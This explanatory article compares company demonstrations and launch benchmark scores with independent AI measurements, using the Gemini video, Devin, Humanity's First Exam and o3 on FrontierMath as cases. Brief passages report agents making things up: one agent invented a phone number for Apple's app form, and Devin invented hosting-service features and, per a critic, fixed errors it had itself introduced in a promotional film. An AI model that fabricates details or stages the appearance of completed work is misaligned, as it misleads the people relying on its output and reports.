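# Independent Measurement of AI Capability Claims Compared with Curated Demonstrations

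## What a demonstration can show and what a measurement adds

AI capability evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how often it succeeds, and in what circumstances. Most of what the public hears about AI capabilities comes from the companies that build the systems, through videos, live demonstrations and scores in launch announcements. University groups, government institutes and specialist testers also run tests, and their results sometimes support the companies' claims and sometimes do not. The methods are still new, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

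A *demonstration* shows a system performing tasks under conditions, with both the tasks and the conditions chosen by the party making the claim, such as a company's film of its household robot folding a shirt. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a *launch benchmark* is a benchmark score that a developer publishes when it releases a model, such as 80% on a set of programming problems. An *independent measurement* is a test whose tasks, conditions, scoring and publication the claimant does not control. For example, a university group might buy access to the same model, test it on problems the group chose itself, and publish the score whatever it is.

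The difference lies in who makes the choices. A demonstration can be perfectly honest, and an independent measurement can be badly done.

An honest demonstration proves that something is possible at least once, such as a robot folding a shirt. That may be enough for an engineer who doubted that any machine could handle cloth. A hotel laundry thinking of buying forty robots also needs to know how many shirts in a hundred they fold successfully, how well they work under different conditions (wet shirts, towels, a dim basement), and how they compare with the people who do the folding now. The *baseline* for that comparison is the performance of people, or of the existing method, on the same tasks under the same conditions. Without it, the laundry might be impressed by a robot that folds thirty shirts an hour when its own staff fold two hundred.

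People can agree on every fact of a demonstration and still disagree about what to compare the result with. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such disagreement. The AI company Anthropic had its Claude models write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and the result could compile the Linux kernel. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics compared the compiler with what a competent compiler engineer would have produced and judged it inferior.

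### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system succeeds at a task one time in five. Few people would buy it. But the firm can film the task ten times and keep the best take. All ten takes fail with probability 0.8^10, about 11%, so the chance of at least one filmable success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A system with success rate p succeeds at least once in k takes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even if the system works only one time in twenty, a crew willing to shoot 59 takes has a 95% chance of getting the firm its film. The formula assumes that the takes are independent. A real crew learns between takes, for example by moving the lamp or picking a stiffer shirt, which raises the probability further.

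The film omits the *denominator*, the number of attempts behind the reported successes. A single success looks the same on video whether there was one attempt or 59.

Knowing the denominator helps less than one might expect when it is small. Say the firm invites reporters, runs the robot three times in front of them, and it succeeds every time. Nobody has hidden any failures. How bad could the robot still be? If its true success rate is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability p^n. The usual convention, 95% confidence, keeps every rate at which an unbroken run would still turn up at least 5% of the time. Setting p^n = 0.05 gives the lowest such rate:

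p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row, no failures | Lowest true rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The bound is not an estimate of the robot's success rate, so a robot that has folded three shirts out of three may well be excellent. But three trials cannot distinguish it from a robot that fails more often than it works.

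Medical statisticians use the mirror image of this formula to study harms that nobody has seen yet. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, showed that if none of n patients suffers a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause some permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can say with 90% confidence that the combination's true rate of hearing loss is below 31%. That is enough evidence to justify a larger trial but far too little to call the treatment safe, an inference Carter and Woolson warn against.

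The same arithmetic applies to published AI scores. *Reliability* is how often a system succeeds on repeats of the same task or a close variant. A customer-service program that obeys "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is unreliable, however good its average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an agent (an AI system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) that succeeds on a task 70% of the time. Over five independent attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. Developers often report the more generous figure, called pass@k. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, asks testers to state how they combine repeated attempts, because the choice changes what the score measures.

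In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify this. For each task, they run the agent several times, take its success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)^2. The result is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and only 0.16 for the 70% agent. Since an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the measure has to be used alongside accuracy. It is still useful because a buyer can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that vary from run to run. Their overall reliability score also includes robustness to changed wording and faulty tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, that score improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose. With only two benchmarks, and no models newer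 than late 2025 in the version of the analysis the group sent to NIST, the result does not settle how later models behave.

How reliable a tool needs to be depends on how it is used. The Princeton University researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool whose output a person checks but inadequate for one that acts alone.

### Which scores reach the announcement

A benchmark score published at launch has an advantage over a filmed demonstration because it accounts for every problem the model attempted. If a model solved 400 of 500 problems, the score includes the 100 failures. But the developer can still choose which scores to publish, or test several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

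Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 major developers in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of high-school competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A reader comparing two models will therefore often find few or no scores that both developers published.

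Developers may present even a shared benchmark as a test of different abilities. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, yet only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. Some developers listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. In addition, 36 of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a company that then used them on its own model. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Developers kept citing the exam, and more than 60% of the year's mentions of it came after that report.

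Baack and colleagues conclude that launch benchmarks work less as standard instruments than as "flexible narrative devices". Their data are strong evidence that the scores are hard to compare, but weaker evidence about developers' motives. The 63.2% is a share of benchmarks, not of mentions, so a few popular tests can exist alongside many rarely used ones. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, for which nobody would expect the same tests. The study leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often report more.

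*SLR-Eval* (2026), a later survey, does include them, but only for coding. It covers October 2025 to October 2026 and lists 39 releases from six developers that reported at least one public coding benchmark, with 26 different benchmarks among them. In 24 of the 26, each task states in advance what the program must do, and the grader checks whether it does it. No benchmark's public description mentions tasks about judging whether the requirement itself makes sense, which is a good part of what working programmers argue about. A developer could publish all 26 scores without having tested whether its model can make that judgment.

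A missing benchmark score often doesn't mean that a model did badly. Several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so it no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, and says such gaps are often a deliberate reporting choice, not evidence of weakness. It adds that a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a score was left out for one of those reasons or because the test is no longer informative.

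Public tests are also vulnerable to *contamination*, in which test questions or answers reach a model during training and its score then overstates its ability. A model that has read the published solutions to a mathematics competition can repeat them without being able to solve a fresh problem. The remedy is a *held-out test*, a set of questions kept from the developer so that it cannot prepare the model for them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they could not have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Kapoor and colleagues point out that training tasks may still closely resemble the hidden ones, and a model can then score well without the wider skill.

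Outside testers make choices too, and theirs can push a score down. *Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time. For example, a tester may let a model use a calculator and check its answer instead of demanding an immediate reply. Much of elicitation happens through the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold lets a model run the code it has just written, read the error message and try again. Developers know their own models and have a strong incentive to elicit them well. An outsider on a small budget may run the same model on default settings and miss some of its abilities. NAAIMES warns of this error and of the opposite one, in which testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score. When a launch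 score and an outside score disagree, dishonesty is one possible explanation, but usually not the first to check.

### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations are still useful. A filmed demonstration costs little compared with a test that has hundreds of tasks and a human baseline. It can be released the same week an ability appears, and anyone can understand it. It can also reveal abilities that benchmarks miss or don't yet cover. For example, an agent that is able to do a job may fail a benchmark task because it hits a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In a single, closely watched run, a person can solve the puzzle for the agent and record that they did.

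Kapoor and colleagues defend such small, closely watched trials in real settings, and ran one. They asked an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw, to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, but they wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, privacy policies, compliance forms and a review process it did not control, which researchers had studied much less than coding. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. It spent roughly another $975 checking whether Apple had replied before Apple approved the app ten days later.

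None of the researchers worked for Anthropic, but their study, like a demonstration, had a sample size of one. Unlike a film of the app going live, though, their record includes the problems and the human help. People stepped in five times: four times because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing.

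By the formula above, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Raising the lower bound to 95% would take 59 successful submissions, or about $59,000 if each run cost the same. For the C compiler, which cost about $20,000 to produce, the same number of runs would cost more than $1 million. The first evidence that an AI can do a long, expensive task will therefore nearly always come from a handful of runs. That is enough for some decisions. The researchers told Apple what they had done four weeks before they published, because if one agent could get an app through review, app stores had reason to prepare for many more.

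## Filmed demonstrations: Google's Gemini video and the coding agent Devin

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of AI models that handle images as well as text, and released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". It shows a person putting objects in front of a camera and talking about them, while the model seems to watch and answer immediately. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video as the best way to understand Gemini's abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

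Google's staff took still frames from the footage, sent them to Gemini with typed questions, and dubbed in the conversation later, so the model received neither speech nor video. Alexander Chen, a creative director at Google, explained much of the method in *How it's Made* (2023), a post Google published at the same time as the film. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compares his account with what viewers saw.

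| In the film | How Google got the result |
|---|---|
| Gemini answers spoken questions about live video | Staff typed the questions and sent still frames |
| The answers come almost at once | Google cut the delays and shortened the answers |
| A person squeezes a rubber duck and remarks that it squeaks, and Gemini works out what it is | Staff sent a still of the duck, then typed that it squeaks when squeezed |
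| Gemini follows a ball hidden under one of three moving cups | Staff told Gemini where the ball started and sent stills of the swaps |
| Gemini looks at a map and invents a guessing game | Staff typed the rules and gave examples of a wrong and a right guess |

Putting worked examples into a prompt is a standard and honest form of elicitation, but in the cup trick it changed which ability the viewer saw. Chen's team gave Gemini a way of writing down where the ball was ("empty, empty, ball"), showed it pictures of two swaps with the answers filled in, and left it to complete the third. Gemini did so and correctly recounted all three moves. This required some ability to interpret images and keep track of the ball. Following a live shuffle also requires noticing when a swap happens, which Gemini did not have to do because a person had already picked out the relevant frames.

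A hint could affect Gemini's answer just as much. When Chen showed it a photograph of a fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors only after he put all three hand shapes in one picture and added "Hint: it's a game."

Chen also wrote that Gemini would not always solve the cup puzzle and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. Assembly, a trade magazine, reported that Google's researchers picked the best interactions for the film. Chen gave no count of attempts, so Gemini's success rate on the filmed tasks is unknown.

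### Google's disclosure and defence

In the film's YouTube description, which Android Authority quotes, Google disclosed only that it had reduced delays and shortened answers. Anyone who read it would reasonably conclude that they had watched a real conversation with the pauses taken out. Google disclosed its use of stills and typed prompts separately, in Chen's post, and this became widely known after Bloomberg Opinion reported on it.

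A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the film showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and was meant to inspire developers. Days later Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, called the film "completely real" apart from some shortening, as Robison reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023). Nobody has shown that Google made up Gemini's answers, so the defence holds for those, but it does not cover the most striking thing about the film, the impression that Gemini was listening and watching live.

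The map game is harder to judge. In the film, the user asks Gemini to "come up with a game idea", but Chen's post does not include this request. The BBC concluded that Gemini had not invented the game. That is the natural reading, although Chen said he was describing only some of the prompting behind the film.

The National Advertising Division, which monitors advertising in the United States, later opened an inquiry into whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video, and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to unlist the film, which stayed available alongside Chen's explanation. The division did not review the claims on their merits, so it made no finding on whether Google had misled anyone.

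The film overstated what Gemini could do in December 2023, but later Gemini models could do much of what it appeared to show. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* describes a model that processes video with sound. In most of Google's tests, that model received one frame per second, up to 256 frames. It still worked from stills, but a fixed rule selected them, whereas in 2023 a person who knew the trick had chosen them. By 2026 Google also had a model for real-time interaction, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, according to a conference summary from AI Engineer.

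### Devin's launch

The start-up Cognition launched Devin on 12 March 2024 as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". Devin is an agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". According to Outlook Business, the company also said that Devin had passed practical interviews at leading AI companies and completed paid jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

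Cognition also tested Devin on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users and developers reported in open-source software projects. Automated tests check whether a model's fix works. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gave Devin's success rate as 13.86% (79 of 570 problems), with an asterisk because the company had used a random quarter of the benchmark. With a sample of that size, the rate on the full benchmark would probably lie between 11% and 17%. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that had been told which files to change.

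So the choice of subset does not explain Devin's lead, though the choice of models used for comparison might explain some of it. The Decoder pointed out that the comparison did not include newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Devin could also run its code and try again, while the earlier models had written each fix in a single pass, so the lead partly reflects a better scaffold. SWE-bench has flaws as a test, but taken at face value the score was a real advance. Devin still failed on about six problems in seven, which is hard to reconcile with "fully autonomous AI software engineer".

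The film that drew the most criticism was "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", in which Devin appeared to complete a freelance job without human help. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, said that Devin had not done the advertised job. Instead, he said, "it generated errors in its own code and then fixed them". According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the client who posted the job then released a video supporting Brown. The client's support is significant because the client knew what the job was. A film of an agent fixing bugs looks impressive, and a viewer who has not read the advertisement cannot easily tell whether the bugs were there before the agent started.

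### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe using it for a month at their company, the AI research lab Answer.AI, on tasks from their own work and interests. The first was to move data from Notion, a note-taking program, into a Google spreadsheet, which Devin did in about an hour with a few minutes of human attention. In another early task, one of them used only his phone to have Devin successfully build a tracker for the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn. These successes encouraged the team to give Devin more tasks.

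Out of 20 tasks, they counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Success | Failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Two of Devin's three successes came early, and it succeeded once in the 18 tasks that followed. If the team had stopped after those first two successes and posted a video of them, the video would have been honest and also very effective advertising.

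The failures also took a lot of time. The team asked Devin to put several applications into one deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features. On another task, a team member worked with Devin for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes. The team could not predict which tasks would succeed, even when a new task resembled one that had already worked.

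If the 20 tasks were a random sample of a larger body of work, 3 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Counting the unclear results as successes raises the upper end to 54%. Either way, 20 tasks were enough to rule out an agent that reliably finishes this kind of work.

But the tasks were not a random sample, so the figure of 15% is weak evidence of how Devin would perform outside Answer.AI. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks that the company depends on and many programmers never use. Devin might have done better with more common tools. The team members were also new to Devin and wondered whether they were using it wrong. They graded the results without fixed rules and were sometimes generous. For example, they counted research on a chatbot as a success although some of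 the code was wrong. They marked the Railway task as unclear, though no agent could have completed it as they had set it.

In a second small trial, a developer at the AI company Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, and reported in *Testing Devin* (2024) that it fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly at another. The ten tasks cost $212. Bad luck is a less likely explanation now that two teams with different software have had similar experiences, although people disappointed by a product may be more likely to write about it.

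The success rates in both trials were also close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published at launch. The tasks were too different for the match to mean much, but the published score would have given a buyer a better idea of what to expect than the film.

None of this set a lasting limit on what Devin could do. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, used it to factor an 862-bit number from the RSA challenge, a public list of large numbers whose prime factors are very hard to find. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) covers both Lu's record and the one an Anthropic employee set with Claude 16 days later. In both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

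Lu's result was also a demonstration, since Cognition chose the task. But anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them together, without relying on the company's word. This check doesn't show how much of the work Lu did or how many approaches failed first. A buyer in 2026 would need a new trial, because the January 2025 trial tested a much older product.

### Measuring consistency with Humanity's First Exam

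Neither film showed how often the system failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure failure rates on simple questions. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

The Google researchers began with failures shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five AI models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. They grouped the questions in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The exam has 136 families, or 544 questions. Google published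 112 of the questions and, as Rojas reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026), keeps the other 432 private to limit contamination.

To pass a family under the strictest rule, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. Variants are worth testing as well as repeats. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked four older models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. On one benchmark, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed.

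Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, those five passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%, while the weakest model passed 18.6%. When one success in four tries was enough, the best five solved every family. A video that showed only the best of four tries could therefore have made any of those five look perfect.

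*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of question families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families, where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, while it handles the rest almost perfectly. Clustered errors are better for users than random ones, provided users can find out which questions are risky.

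Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions include an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Longer reasoning helped the models much less with images than with text.

The scores do not estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because the exam keeps questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. This is the opposite of the selection in Google's 2023 film, which kept the takes that went well. People also find the questions harder than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, even though the researchers had kept only original questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. Because the raters answered only once, no human figure is comparable to the 85.8%.

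The exam is also not an independent measurement of Google's own models, because Google chose the questions and published the scores. The results did not flatter Google, whose flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, came last of the leading five at 80.5%. The comparison between companies may also be skewed, because four of the five models that the researchers used to pick out difficult questions came from Google and Anthropic, and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the top two places on single tries. This problem has less effect on the gap between a model's single-try score and its strict score.

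Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not the tools around it. An agent such as Devin has to get many steps right in a row. If it got each step right 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random and no chance to correct them, it would fail a 23-step job slightly more often than it succeeded. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, and their errors may cluster as Astra's do, so evaluators can only find their success rate on long jobs by testing them repeatedly on such jobs.

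## A launch score and its re-run: OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A benchmark score includes the failures that a filmed demonstration can leave out, but the system tested may differ from the one customers can buy. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and announced that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, two days after o3 went on sale, the organisation that runs FrontierMath reported that the released model had solved about 10%.

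That organisation is Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished to limit contamination. They range from undergraduate level to problems that can take a specialist several days. Each has one exact answer, often a very large number, so a program can check it and a model has almost no chance of guessing it. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), models may run Python code, and they get one point for a correct final answer, with no partial credit.

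When FrontierMath was released in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. Epoch AI later got a rough human baseline by having eight teams compete on a selection of the problems. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the teams' performance at about 20% to 30%, though the selection had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark.

### What OpenAI announced

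Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the score in a live stream, saying that "in aggressive test time settings we're able to get over 25%", according to Coconote's transcript. Test-time computing is the work a model does while answering a question, rather than during training. Chen disclosed that OpenAI had used a lot of it but did not say how much.

OpenAI's chart, reproduced by The Decoder, put o3 at 25.2% on FrontierMath and the previous best model at 2.0%. Gülen (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that Epoch's later figure matched a lower-bound score for o3 that OpenAI had also included in its December results. A launch-day thread quoted in the newsletter thezvi described FrontierMath as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated".

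### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

Until that day, Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch then added a line to its research paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. By January, Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

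Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, but Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with its contributors.

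Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said, according to The Decoder, that Epoch could not vouch for it without first testing o3 on the held-out problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer criticised Epoch's "muddled" statements about those problems, which Glazer described as still in development.

A developer with the solutions could train a model on them, or use the problems repeatedly to guide its research. Either would raise the score without an equal gain in mathematical ability. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's 10% result isn't such evidence, because OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in Epoch's test, and a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored well on it. This argument is weaker because the two tests used different models.

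Later OpenAI models offer a more direct check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems, it would have had to reach about 15 percentage points to be so. On Tier 4, a separate group of the hardest problems, the model solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not, which was not a significant difference either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

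These results give no sign that OpenAI's models generally do better on the problems OpenAI can see, but they cannot settle what happened with o3. OpenAI also has the questions for all 290 problems in the main set, so even the held-out problems do not meet the strict definition of a held-out test.

### Why the two scores differed

Epoch published its result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, was among those who reported the discrepancy with OpenAI's score. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% ranges for the two scores do not overlap. The range is roughly 19% to 32% for OpenAI's score, which came from a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and 7% to 14% for Epoch's, which came from a version with 290.

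OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a different benchmark, that the o3 it released was not the model it had previewed in December. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run both versions on FrontierMath, so the change's effect on the score is unknown.

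The preview also had more computing time. Mark Chen mentioned this at the launch, and OpenAI later told ARC Prize that customers would not get the same amount. Epoch limited how much text a model could process on each problem, usually to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). GPT-5, a later model, scored 29% instead of 25% when Epoch raised the limit tenfold. Since GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of the problems, some of that rise was probably luck.

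Computing time can also go into repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run, and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Its score from 32 attempts could reach 46% only if a correct answer were selected every time one appeared. Even that would be 1.6 times its single-run score, while OpenAI's score for o3 was 2.5 times Epoch's. Extra attempts might have helped o3 more, since it was a weaker model with more room to improve, but OpenAI has not published how many attempts it used.

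The two scores also came from different sets of problems, a documented difference that probably cannot account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the newer set of 290 kept all 180, and the same model, run in the same way, failed every problem Epoch had added, it would still have scored 15.5%. For the change of problems alone to bring the score down to 10%, Epoch would have had to drop many of the problems o3 had solved.

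The scaffold is the least documented cause. Epoch gave each model a Python tool that stopped after 30 seconds and kept no state between calls. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, but notes that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests. Tools can change which problems a model solves. In Epoch's 2025 comparison, ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

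Epoch has since shown that an outside tester can let a developer use its own tools without giving up control of the test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a research assistant for mathematicians that ran with its own tools and no limit on tokens. Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. A similar test of the o3 preview could have confirmed or corrected the 25% score.

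Both scores can be accurate. OpenAI reported what an experimental system achieved with a large amount of computing, and Epoch reported what the released o3 achieved with less. Epoch's score is better supported, because Epoch published its prompt, limits and code, and anyone could buy the model it tested, while OpenAI's score rests on the company's word. Epoch's score could still underestimate what the released o3 could do, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have raised it.

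A careful reader in December 2024 could have learned that the 25% depended on heavy computing and that OpenAI had also reported a lower figure, but not how much computing each problem took, how many attempts o3 made or which tools it had. OpenAI also did not say in the announcement that it owned the problems or that it would sell a different model under the same name.

### ARC Prize's tests of both versions

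ARC Prize tested both the preview and the released o3, so its results provide a second comparison. In each puzzle of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 5%.

The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

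| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

The released model did much worse here too, even though the same organisation had run both tests. This supports the view that the two versions of o3 differed, and that the gap on FrontierMath did not come only from Epoch's methods. The top score in ARC Prize's December test was also expensive. At prices ARC Prize later applied, the preview cost about $26 per puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

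The comparison still does not separate the effect of the model from that of the computing time, and the two models were also trained differently. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose and do not include the 100 test puzzles. OpenAI did not directly train the released model on puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize had no version of the preview without this training to test, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

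ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at high reasoning effort. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%. Answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first, so publishing the 82% alone would have misleadingly made the released model look as good as the preview. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

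### How often launch scores hold up

The o3 case attracted attention because the gap was large. To find out whether such gaps are common, Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The comparison covered eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each the best that Epoch AI had tested from its developer. For each model, Epoch AI checked whether the two scores differed by more than the statistical error of its own measurement.

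| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

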